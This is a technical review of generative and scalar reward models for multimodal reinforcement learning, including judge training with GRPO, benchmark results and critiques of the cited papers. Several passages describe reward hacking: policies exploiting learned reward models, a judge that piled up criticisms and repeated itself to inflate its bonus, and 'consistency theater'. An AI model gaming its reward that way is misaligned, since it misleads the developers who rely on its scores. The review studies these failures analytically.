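# Generative Reward Models in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning: From Scalar Scores to Written Judgments, and the Risks

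## Scalar scores, written judgments and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a fixed rule can supply the score by checking the answer against the known result. No such rule exists for most of what people ask of an AI system, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score the outputs. The older kind of reward model outputs a single number. The newer kind, called a generative reward model or "judge", gives its verdict as text, and recent judges write out a comparison of the answers first. Developers built judges for text first and then for multimodal models, which are language models that also take images or video as input.

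*MSRL* (Wang, Huo et al., 2026), which presents a method for training multimodal judges, illustrates the task with a picture and a question about what a kayaker is wearing. Suppose the photograph shows a yellow jacket. The model being trained, called the policy, produces two answers. Answer A is "A yellow jacket." Answer B is "A red life vest and a helmet, standard equipment for white water." Someone marks A as better. The photograph, question, two answers and mark form one preference pair. A reward model learns from many thousands of these pairs and then scores new answers that nobody has compared.

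### Two ways to learn from a preference pair

A scalar reward model is usually an ordinary language model modified to output a score instead of text. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) took a working multimodal model and replaced its final layer, which picks the next word, with a "score head". The head averages the model's internal representation of the whole input (photograph, question and one answer) and converts it into one number. They froze the parts that process images and trained only the language part and the new head.

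The training rule comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that A wins is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the label favors A, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

If the model gives the yellow jacket 2.0 and the red vest 1.0, the gap is 1, the probability that A wins is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, so training corrects the model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the gap enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 would therefore give the same loss, and a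 score of 2.0 on its own doesn't mean that an answer is good.

A judge keeps the layer that produces words. Its input is an instruction, the photograph, the question and both answers, and its output is a label, "A" or "B". Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, a text-only study, give a sample instruction that asks which response is better on quality, relevance and clarity. Write s for that whole input and π(A | s) for the probability that the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is "A". The loss on the verdict token is then

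loss = −log π(A | s)

If the judge puts 0.73 on "A", the loss is about 0.31, the same figure as before.

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and turns the logits into probabilities. When there are only two possible labels, the probability of "A" equals σ applied to the gap between the two logits, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of scores. GRAM derives this for a variant with label smoothing, which treats each training label as slightly doubtful. Smoothing adds ε times the logit gap to the loss. At GRAM's setting of ε = 0.1, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.41, and the loss is lowest when the judge gives the training label a probability of 90%. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

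So a judge that goes straight to its verdict closely resembles a scalar model. One difference is that the scalar model scores each answer without seeing the other. If A beats B by 1, and B beats a third answer by 1, then A must beat the third by 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A judge that reads two answers side by side doesn't have this constraint, and Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, consider this greater generality an advantage. However, the judge's verdict may depend on which answer comes first. GRAM therefore shows each pair in both orders and averages the results. If the yellow jacket gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.66 when it comes second, the average is 0.73.

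The two designs part company when the judge reasons before its verdict. It might write that the jacket in the photograph is yellow and that answer B names a vest that isn't there, and only then output "A". The probability of the verdict now depends on the text in front of it. Writing t for that text, Mahan and colleagues train on the sum of two losses:

loss = −log π(t | s) − log π(A | s, t)

The new term requires reasoning for the judge to imitate, but preference pairs record only which answer won. Developers can use reasoning from a stronger model, keep the judge's own reasoning when it reaches the labeled verdict, or train the judge itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that match the label. The reasoning also varies from run to run, so any single verdict is one sample from many possible ones.

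### Why developers turned to judges, and what judges cost

The most common argument for written judgments is that scalar models don't use what language models do best, which is generate text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), a text-only study of mathematics and word puzzles, supports this with a problem about a man who replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Two of the services cost $10 each, less 20% for the bundle, but the proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and counts only one $10 charge. A scalar model gave this wrong solution a correctness score of 0.999. A judge that wrote out its reasoning found the missing $10 and gave a score of 0.0015. In a second example, which contained an algebra mistake, the scalar model gave 0.827 and the judge gave 0.438, a much less decisive result. The researchers picked both cases as illustrations, so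 the examples show the kind of mistake that written reasoning can catch, but not how often it does.

Zhang and colleagues computed those judge scores by having the judge write 32 separate checks of each solution and averaging the probability it assigned to "Yes, correct" at the end of each. The extra computing time improves accuracy, at least when the judge's errors vary between attempts. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A scalar model returns the same number for the same input, so averaging repeated runs would not change its score.

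Judges also accept written criteria. A developer who wants short answers about the kayaker, or wants to penalize mentions of objects that aren't in the photograph, can say so in the instruction. A standard scalar model learns its standard of quality only from its training pairs, so changing that standard requires new pairs and more training. *Omni-Reward* (2025) builds this flexibility into its test data, for which annotators wrote criteria for each prompt and then labeled the answers against them, across text, images, video and other media.

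Written judgments also include explanations. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize bare scores and rankings for not showing users the reasoning behind them. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) treats the written rationale as the fundamental difference between the two designs, but objects that many judges still end with a coarse yes or no, which gives a policy little to learn from.

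These are the developers' own reasons, and they don't all carry over to training. *RRC* (2026) compared judges and scalar models built on the same small text model and trained with equal data. The judges were much better at ranking answers but only marginally better as a source of scores for reinforcement learning.

The main disadvantage of a reasoning judge is that it has to generate text for every score, whereas a scalar model reads an answer once and outputs a number. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists higher latency as the usual drawback of generative models and suggests lighter or staged checking where volume is high. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) reports that a multimodal judge with 7 billion parameters takes about 1 second to give a direct answer and about 3 seconds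 with a brief rationale. At those speeds, judging a training step with 512 outputs, a size that DeepSeek has used, would take about 26 minutes with rationales instead of 9 without. Running many copies of the judge in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, which long reasoning or 32 votes per answer would multiply.

The success of training a judge can also depend on the starting model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a set of human preference labels for text, reports a failed first attempt to train a judge from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model. Training succeeded only with a model that already reasoned before responding.

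### Rewards that a rule can check

If the correct answer to the kayaker question is stored, training doesn't need a reward model. A few lines of code can compare the policy's answer with the stored one and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of text models, introduced the name. Its training kept the usual objective for learning from preferences but replaced the reward model with a checking function, using roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction following. A correct output earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. Adding a reward model's scores to the check gave noisier results than using the check alone.

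Verifiable rewards work much the same way with images. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the policy answers a question about an image and receives a binary reward based on whether its answer matches the known one. The reward can also be graded. When the task is to draw a box around an object, *Visual-RFT++* (2026) bases the reward on the overlap between the policy's box and the correct one, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

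Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to update the policy from rewards, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a text-only paper on mathematics, introduced GRPO. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in an output. GRPO drops that model and instead samples several outputs for the same prompt, then compares each output's reward with the group's average.

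Suppose the policy answers the kayaker question four times, saying yellow once and naming other colors three times. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. GRPO gives each output an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that mean, is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The correct output gets 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. These figures use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared distances by the group size. Some software divides by one less, which would give +1.5 and −0.5, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among those that affect the estimate.

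The update then makes the tokens of the yellow answer more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely. To limit how far the policy changes, clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability more than a set fraction from its old value in a single update, and a penalty term pulls the policy back toward a fixed reference model.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer in its group, so the only correct answer in a group of 16 gets about +3.87. Every token in an output shares the same advantage, so training reinforces a lucky guess as much as an answer based on a careful look at the photograph. *ASTERISM* (2026) raises this problem for questions about several images, where the reward can't distinguish an answer based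 on all the images from an answer based on only one.

RLVR and GRPO can each be used without the other, though people often mention them together. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model and 64 outputs per question, and *Tulu 3* used RLVR with PPO. DeepSeek combined RLVR and GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 outputs per question and rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic. The company did not use learned reward models for those tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs, a failure known as reward hacking.

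### One kind of check, two jobs

Verifiable rewards can train the policy, as above. They can also train the judge, and the two uses are easy to mix up.

When a developer trains a judge this way, the judge is the policy during that run. Its prompt contains the photograph, the question and both answers, and it outputs reasoning and a verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues give their judge, UnifiedReward-Think, 1 point for the required layout and 1 point for a verdict that exactly matches the preference label. Suppose the judge evaluates the kayaker pair four times, always in the required layout, and picks the labeled answer once. The rewards are 2, 1, 1, 1. Subtracting the mean cancels the layout point that all four share, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The reward depends only on the layout and the verdict, not on the content of the reasoning.

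The finished judge can then score outputs on tasks that have no stored answer, such as writing a caption for the kayaker photograph that would suit a travel magazine. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the team behind CompassMax-V3-Thinking trained a judge with GRPO on a fixed set of preference labels, then froze it before they began training the policy. When they had a reference answer, the policy received a reward of 1 if the judge rated its output at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. This is one of several ways to turn verdicts into rewards.

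In that second run, nothing checks the judge. Its verdict on a new caption is a prediction of which caption the labelers would have chosen, and the policy's reward is only as accurate as that prediction, however strict the rule used to train the judge was.

Even the strict rule checks the judge against a label that may be wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues call the preference label the "ground truth", a common but slightly misleading term, since the label records a choice that someone made. If a hurried annotator had preferred the red life vest because the answer sounded expert, the judge would earn its point for making the same choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data.

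Human annotators often disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had people relabel text pairs without AI tools, and the new labels matched the original human ones for 81% of the pairs it classed as objective and 76% of those it classed as subjective. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, a text dataset, and found that even ratings of correctness differed by two or more points for 42% of items. For multimodal data, *Omni-Reward* had three annotators label each pair and discarded 15% of instances because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Discarding these instances makes the remaining labels more consistent, but three annotators can still agree on a wrong answer.

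The labeler may also be a machine. For general questions about images, Zang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare answers and decide which to mark as rejected. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for *DeepSeek-R1* on 66,000 pairs that another of its models had labeled by comparing each pair four times in shuffled order. For mathematics, however, Zang and colleagues labeled answers by checking them against known solutions. These labels track correctness, and a judge that learns to match them learns something different from one that learns to match taste, though the same training set includes both kinds of label under the same name.

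### From scalar models to reasoning judges

Training from preferences began with scalar models. According to Wu and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues pioneered the approach in 2017 on Atari games and robotics tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2022 with InstructGPT. ImageReward brought preference training to image generation in 2023. In 2022, Bai and colleagues replaced some of the human labelers with a language model that followed a written list of principles.

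Prompted judges appeared in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues asked strong language models, with no special training, to say which answer was better. Mahan and colleagues report that the verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agreed with each other. Other teams, including Kim and colleagues with Prometheus, were fine-tuning language models to act as judges that same year. In 2024, *Generative Verifiers* (August) and *Generative Reward Models* (October) trained judges as reward models and compared them directly with scalar reward models, using only text.

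Multimodal work lagged somewhat behind. As late as January 2025, Zang and colleagues presented a scalar model to address a shortage of public multimodal reward models, and used it to train a chat model with PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* appeared the same month, and its method, GRPO with rule-based rewards, turned out to work for training judges as well as problem solvers. By May, Wang, Li and colleagues had used it to train UnifiedReward-Think, which they describe as the first reasoning judge to cover both the understanding and the generation of images and video. The 2026 *MSRL* paper already calls generative reward modeling the standard approach for multimodal models. Scalar models haven't disappeared, though. *DeepSeek-R1* used one to reward helpfulness, and *ASTERISM* notes that recent multimodal models often combine verifiable rewards with rewards from preference models during training.

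## Experiments on training a judge with verifiable rewards

In May 2025, two teams presented multimodal judges they had trained with verifiable rewards. Both teams started with worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that a model already produces occasionally, and an ordinary multimodal model seldom writes a careful comparison of two answers. UnifiedReward-Think, built by Wang, Li and colleagues, shows the usual order of steps most clearly.

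### UnifiedReward-Think, stage by stage

Wang, Li and colleagues started with UnifiedReward, an earlier judge trained jointly on images and video that wrote brief rationales at most. They wanted it to write long comparisons, but no large collection of these existed to train it on.

The researchers first drew 10,000 pairs of generated images from existing preference datasets and had GPT-4o compare each pair in a fixed layout, with scores out of 10 for each image on several qualities, then a total, then a winner. In a sample output from the finished judge, one picture of a boy eating ramen gets 9 for matching the caption, 8 for aesthetics and 9 for realism, while another gets 8, 7 and 7, so the first wins by 26 to 22. The researchers kept the 5,000 or so GPT-4o comparisons that picked the image labeled as preferred and trained UnifiedReward to imitate them. Random guessing would also match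 about half the labels, so passing this filter is weak evidence that the reasoning is good. This stage mainly has to teach the layout. When the team used a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to write the examples, the finished judge's scores changed by at most 1.1 points.

The next step was rejection sampling. The judge wrote its own comparisons for roughly 100,000 remaining pairs, which covered generated images, generated videos, and answers to questions about both. The team kept the comparisons whose verdicts matched the labels and trained the judge on them.

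The pairs that the judge got wrong went to the last stage, GRPO. For each pair, the judge wrote eight comparisons and received rewards for their format and verdicts. Splitting the data this way saves compute, since the judge learns nothing in GRPO from pairs it always gets right. *MSRL* also trains its judge in stages.

### Which stages helped

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the judge after each stage and trained versions that skipped a stage. The figures below show the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, on which the judge picked the labeled answer. The first column comes from VL-RewardBench, a test with 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images. The next two come from GenAI-Bench and the last from VideoGen-RewardBench.

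| Version of the judge | Questions about images | Generated images | Generated videos, first test | Generated videos, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| After worked examples | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO (finished) | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Finished, but giving only a verdict | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |
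| Trained without rejection sampling | 70.4 | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| UnifiedReward plus GRPO, no reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

Training on the worked examples alone made the judge slightly worse on every test. The paper credits GRPO with the largest gains, but rejection sampling improved scores more over the preceding stage than GRPO did in all four columns. GRPO looks better when gains are measured from the original UnifiedReward, because on video rejection sampling did little more than recover what the first stage had lost.

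The paper also argues that reasoning is essential, since GRPO without it reached only 69.0 on questions about images. That version also skipped rejection sampling, so a fairer comparison is with the version that reasons but skips rejection sampling, which scored 70.4. Reasoning then adds 1.4 points on image questions and between 0.3 and 0.8 on the other tests. These differences are small, since the sampling error on a single score with 1,250 pairs is about 1.3 points.

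The trained judge also scores less than a point lower when it gives its verdict without writing anything first. If this holds in practice, a developer could train a judge to reason and then have it skip the written reasoning, saving most of the compute that reasoning takes.

All of these figures measure agreement with labels on a fixed set of pairs, so they can show which step helps a judge pick the labeled answer, but not whether the judge is safe to train against. During training, a policy shifts its outputs toward whatever the judge scores highly, including kinds of output that no test set contains. A judge could gain six points in the table and still have a flaw that a policy would exploit. The same limit applies to the accuracy figures for the other judges below.

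### R1-Reward: unstable training and contradictory verdicts

The other May 2025 paper, *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 preference pairs, roughly half of them with human labels. GPT-4o wrote a worked comparison for each pair, with up to three attempts to reach the labeled verdict. The reinforcement learning stage used only the pairs on which GPT-4o needed a second attempt or failed altogether.

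Training collapsed when the team used Reinforce++, a standard algorithm related to GRPO that compares each output with the average of the whole batch. The judge ended up writing garbled text until it hit the length limit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to two features of the algorithm's calculation.

One problem is the scaling of advantages. Choosing between two answers is easy to learn, so late in training nearly every verdict in a batch may be right. If 255 are right and one is wrong, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of the rewards gives the wrong one an advantage of about −16 and each right one +0.06. The team's modified algorithm, StableReinforce, sets any advantage above 3 or below −3 to zero. But with plain rewards of 0 and 1, this filter discards every mistake in a batch once the judge gets more than 90% of the batch right.

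The other is that the usual clipping formula puts no ceiling on the loss when an output has a negative advantage and one of its tokens has become much more likely. In the paper's example, a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, which makes it about 20,000 times more likely. With an advantage of −1, that token contributes a loss of about 20,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary token. StableReinforce caps the ratio of new to old probability at 1,000.

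A third problem had nothing to do with arithmetic. The judge would sometimes argue that answer 2 was better and then output "1". If the label happened to be 1, it earned the full reward, and training strengthened the habit. The researchers brought in a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, to check whether the reasoning and the verdict agreed, and set the reward as follows:

reward = verdict × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

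Each term is 1 or 0. When the output is in the right format, a correct verdict earns 2 if the reasoning supports it and 1.5 if it doesn't. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 whether or not the reasoning supports it, because the formula multiplies the consistency score by the verdict score, which is 0.

R1-Reward reached 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 64.8% after training on the worked examples alone. It reached 69.0% without the advantage filter and 67.4% without the cap on the ratio. The paper gives no accuracy figure for R1-Reward without the consistency check, reporting only that removing the check led to hallucinations and unstable evaluation.

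The team also trained a scalar reward model from the same base on the same data, and it scored only 56.4%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to their judge seeing both answers together, so the result is weaker evidence for reasoning than it looks. Data matters too, since the scalar model of Zang and colleagues, trained on over a million samples, scored 65.8% on the same test.

The paper's claim that the judge could potentially classify every pair correctly deserves less weight. It is based on the finding that when the judge gave 15 verdicts on each pair, at least one was right almost every time. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would also produce at least one right answer in 15 tries more than 99.99% of the time.

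*IVT-Guard* (2026) uses a later version of the consistency check to train a detector of AI-made content. It removes the detector's verdict from the output and has a second model infer a verdict from the reasoning alone. The consistency reward is positive only when the inferred verdict, the stated verdict and the label all match.

### Tying the reasoning to the image

A judge's reasoning can support its verdict and still misdescribe the image. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) starts from evidence that a multimodal model's attention to an image weakens as it writes, so a verdict at the end of a long comparison may depend little on the image. Its judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its descriptions, compares the answers on set criteria and scores each from 1 to 10. In the kayaker example, it would note the yellow jacket before checking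 answer B's claim about a red vest.

This layout helped a little even without training. On Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a harder successor to earlier tests, the layout raised the base model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test used 500 pairs, so the visual reasoning gain could easily be due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues then trained the judge on 70,000 pairs, first with worked examples and then with GRPO. During training it picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced. To correct this, they added a reward for keeping the same preference when the answers are swapped. If the judge preferred the yellow jacket as answer A, it should also prefer it as answer B. The training program swaps the two answers along with the judge's notes on them, deletes the final evaluation and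 scores, and has the judge write those parts again. With this reward, the imbalance largely disappeared.

The total reward is the sum of up to 0.2 for layout, 1 for the right verdict, and 1 for preferring the same answer when the order is swapped. As written, the formula could still give the swap reward to a judge that prefers the wrong answer in both orders. R1-Reward's multiplication would prevent this.

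After training, the judge, MJ1, scored 77.0% on MMRB2, up from 58.5% for its base model and about level with the much larger Gemini 3 Pro at 76.3%. Gemini scored higher on two of the benchmark's four parts. The paper gives no accuracy for a judge trained without the swap reward or without the image descriptions, so readers can't tell how much either contributed to the 18.5-point gain.

Consistency under swapping doesn't prove that a judge looked at the image, either. Kumar and colleagues concede that a model could engage in "consistency theater", writing coherent text that flips correctly but ignores the image. They have some evidence against this, since the untrained model's accuracy and consistency both fell when they gave it images from other questions. But they did not report the same test for the trained judge, which was the one rewarded for consistency under swapping.

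*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge gather evidence. The judge can crop and enlarge part of an image, fetch pages from a long document, or run any of 19 checks on a text, such as a word count. In one example, two answers give different zip codes for a mailing address in a document. The base model accepts the wrong one. ARM-Thinker searches the document, finds the address on page 5 and picks the right answer.

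Ding and colleagues used GRPO in two phases to teach a judge when to use tools. The first phase rewarded any reasonable attempt to call a tool. The second mainly rewarded correct verdicts, with a bonus when a successful tool call came first. They compared this with two simpler designs. With no reward for tools, the judge made about 0.7 calls per judgment and reached 77.5% accuracy. With a fixed bonus for every call, it made about 1.15 calls but reached only 78.5%. The two-phase design performed best, with about 1.12 calls. However, the judge can earn the second-phase bonus even if the tool call did not supply the evidence for the verdict.

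On the team's own benchmark, designed around these tools, accuracy rose from 46.1% for the base model to 64.6%. The trained judge scored 59.2% with the tools switched off, so most of the gain didn't depend on them. The base model did slightly worse with tools, so they didn't help without training. ARM-Thinker's weakest result was on long documents, where it scored 52.4% against 58.7% for GPT-4o. *VR-Thinker* applies a similar idea to video. A judge can take in only a few frames at once, so VR-Thinker lets it fetch more visual evidence while it reasons.

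### One judge for several tasks

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) at Meta address the practical problem of having to maintain a separate judge for every task. They trained a single judge, MT-RL-Judge, with GRPO on about 33,600 examples from six tasks. Each task asks for a yes-or-no verdict on one image, such as whether it is safe, looks natural or matches a caption. They also trained a separate judge on each task, and trained other judges to imitate the labeled answers.

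On these six tasks, training the judge helped a great deal, but the choice of GRPO over imitation hardly mattered. The untrained model averages 67.3 in macro-F1, a measure that gives the rarer class as much weight as the common one. The multi-task judge, MT-RL-Judge, averages 79.7, while the imitation judge trained on all six tasks and the separate GRPO judges both average 79.9. The paper says that MT-RL-Judge did best overall, although its average is slightly below those two.

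A difference appeared when Wu and colleagues gave the judges pairs of images and asked which was safer, after training them only on single images. The imitation judge fell to 49.4, far below the untrained model's 73.1, while MT-RL-Judge rose to 82.2. The gap was smaller on matching images to captions, at 55.8 against 60.6. This is probably the most useful finding in the paper, because a judge in use will often be given new formats. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. MT-RL-Judge also wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the imitation judge had learned to answer in one word, so either the training method or the written reasoning could explain the result.

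### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The reward in all these experiments depends heavily on a choice between two options, which a model can get right by guessing. Suppose a judge correctly identifies the better answer for 60 pairs out of 100 and picks at random on the other 40. About 20 of those picks will be right, so about a quarter of its 80 correct verdicts come from luck. Rejection sampling keeps the reasoning behind those 20, and GRPO reinforces it. The problem is much smaller in mathematics, because a model that reasons badly is unlikely to reach the exact number.

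In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, using text only. They took pairs of answers from the HelpSteer3 dataset, whose human annotators had explained their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge whose developers had rewarded only the verdict. In one illustration, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both factually correct and picks the first for its structure, while the human picks it because the second contains historical errors.

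These shares depend on what counts as flawed. A judge might have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention, and this method would mark it down. The researchers checked the method against 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. Gemini's comparison was right on 45 of them, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

The same 49 critiques showed how hard it is to check reasoning without a human explanation to compare it with. When the team asked a model whether a critique was correct, Gemini was right 73% of the time and the smaller GPT-5 mini 49%. R1-Reward's checker, another small model, has an easier task because it only checks whether the reasoning and verdict agree. It would pass the French Revolution critique, which is consistent but misses the point. The layout in UnifiedReward-Think doesn't ensure sound reasoning either, since a judge can guess a 9 for one image and a 7 for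 the other and still pick the right winner. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that adding up scores ties the verdict to the reasoning, so that a correct verdict is evidence that both are right.

Wang, Wang and colleagues responded by adding the human explanations to the reward. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points overlap enough with the human's. Few datasets include such explanations, so the team trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for pairs that have only a label. They had to keep updating MetaRM as the judge changed, because a frozen version grew less accurate during training.

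The bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks in the paper. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is a little under 2 points. The judge also gave fewer correct verdicts with flawed critiques than other judges of similar size.

At first, the bonus measured only how many of the human's points the judge had covered, and the judge learned to pile up criticisms. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes extra points, but in long runs the judge began repeating itself, and its bonus rose while its verdicts got worse. This is reward hacking during judge training, and it began once the reward relied on another model's reading of the text as well as on a fixed label. To fix it, the researchers had the comparing model check for repetition first.

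*Judging the Justification* (2026), another text-only study, also trains the judge on both rationales and verdicts. Its training data include about 3,000 pairs of rationales, with the better one in each pair marked.

Besides testing their judges' accuracy, Wang, Wang and colleagues used them to train two policies for 100 steps each, one with the new judge and the other with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone. Four outside models compared the policies' answers and preferred the first policy's 52% of the time and the second's 39%, with the rest ties. The first policy also wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain its lead. This result is better evidence than a benchmark score would be that sounder critiques make a judge more useful in training, though 100 steps may be too few for a policy to find a judge's weaknesses.

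## Accuracy tests of scalar and generative reward models

Most comparisons in the last section set a new judge against models with a different base, different data or both. Testing whether written verdicts make a reward model more accurate requires training a scalar model and a judge from the same base on the same pairs. R1-Reward did this, and its judge scored more than 15 points higher than the scalar model. Two later papers repeated the comparison and found much smaller gaps, and on some tests the scalar model scored higher.

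### How the benchmarks work

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) wanted the pairs in *VL-RewardBench* to stay hard as models improved. They had four small multimodal models judge a large pool of pairs from five existing preference datasets, three times each, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Human checkers then removed pairs with wrong labels, poor images or answers that differed only in style, which left 932. Of these, 749 test whether a judge notices false claims about an image, and 183 come from general requests. Another 318 pairs test reasoning. Commercial models answered exam and mathematics questions about images to produce these pairs, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them.

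Because a filter removed easy pairs, a score on VL-RewardBench doesn't translate into an error rate for ordinary use. Qwen2-VL-72B got only 39.5% of the pairs right, worse than chance, while Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks. The filter also weakens one of the paper's main findings, that judges make more errors in perception than in reasoning, because the reasoning pairs never went through it. Li and colleagues report error rates above 67% on basic questions about which objects an image contains, against an average of 42% on reasoning.

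Each judge gives five verdicts per pair, with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict counts. Papers report one of two averages. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so the 749 pairs about false claims dominate. The macro average gives the three groups equal weight. The choice of average can matter more than the design of the reward model. The scalar model from *Omni-Reward* gets 50.8% on general requests, 89.3% on false claims and 60.4% on reasoning. Its overall accuracy is 76.3% and its macro average is 66.8%. The VL-RewardBench figures below are macro averages unless marked otherwise.

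*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) collects 5,211 pairs of answers on correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For the knowledge and mathematics pairs, one model answered each question ten times, and the researchers took one right and one wrong answer so that style wouldn't reveal which was better. Paid experts then read the reasoning behind the right answers and rejected 40% of the pairs because that reasoning was flawed, although a verifiable reward would have given those answers full marks.

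Safety and short visual questions make up 42% of the benchmark. Their answers are often a single word, so picking the better one amounts to answering the question. About half of the safety pairs involve guessing something about a person, such as whether someone in a photograph is rich or poor, and "unclear" is always the right answer. A model that prefers cautious answers can get all of these right without using the photograph.

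Papers also average Multimodal RewardBench scores in different ways. *MSRL* weights four groups equally, although one of them, which combines general and reasoning pairs, makes up nearly half the benchmark. GPT-4o scores 74.9% by that method and 70.8% in a table that uses the standard overall figure. The last section's scores on the harder successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, all come from judges, so they don't help to compare scalar and generative models.

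### MSRL: the same data for both designs

Wang, Huo and colleagues trained a scalar model and a judge at two sizes from InternVL3.5, an open family of multimodal models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right, along with the results for their own method, MSRL, which used much more data.

| Test | Scalar, 4B | Judge, 4B | MSRL, 4B | Scalar, 8B | Judge, 8B | MSRL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
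| VL-RewardBench | 61.2 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.2 | 69.3 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| Generated images | 69.0 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Questions about videos | 72.2 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| Generated videos, first test | 76.4 | 75.9 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| Generated videos, second test | 73.2 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 80.1 |

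The scalar model beats the plain judge on all six tests at 4 billion parameters, but the judge wins four of the six at 8 billion. Sampling error is about 1.6 points on each VL-RewardBench average, so neither gap in the first row is strong evidence of a difference. Increasing model size may help judges more than scalar models, but two sizes are too few to tell.

Wang, Huo and colleagues report in the supplement that the scalar baseline made one pass through the full set of labeled multimodal pairs, but they don't give the size of the set. The pairs came without written reasoning, so both baselines learned from labels alone, and neither had any reinforcement learning. The comparison is therefore between a score and a one-word verdict, which are closely related, as the formulas in the first section showed. It doesn't test written reasoning.

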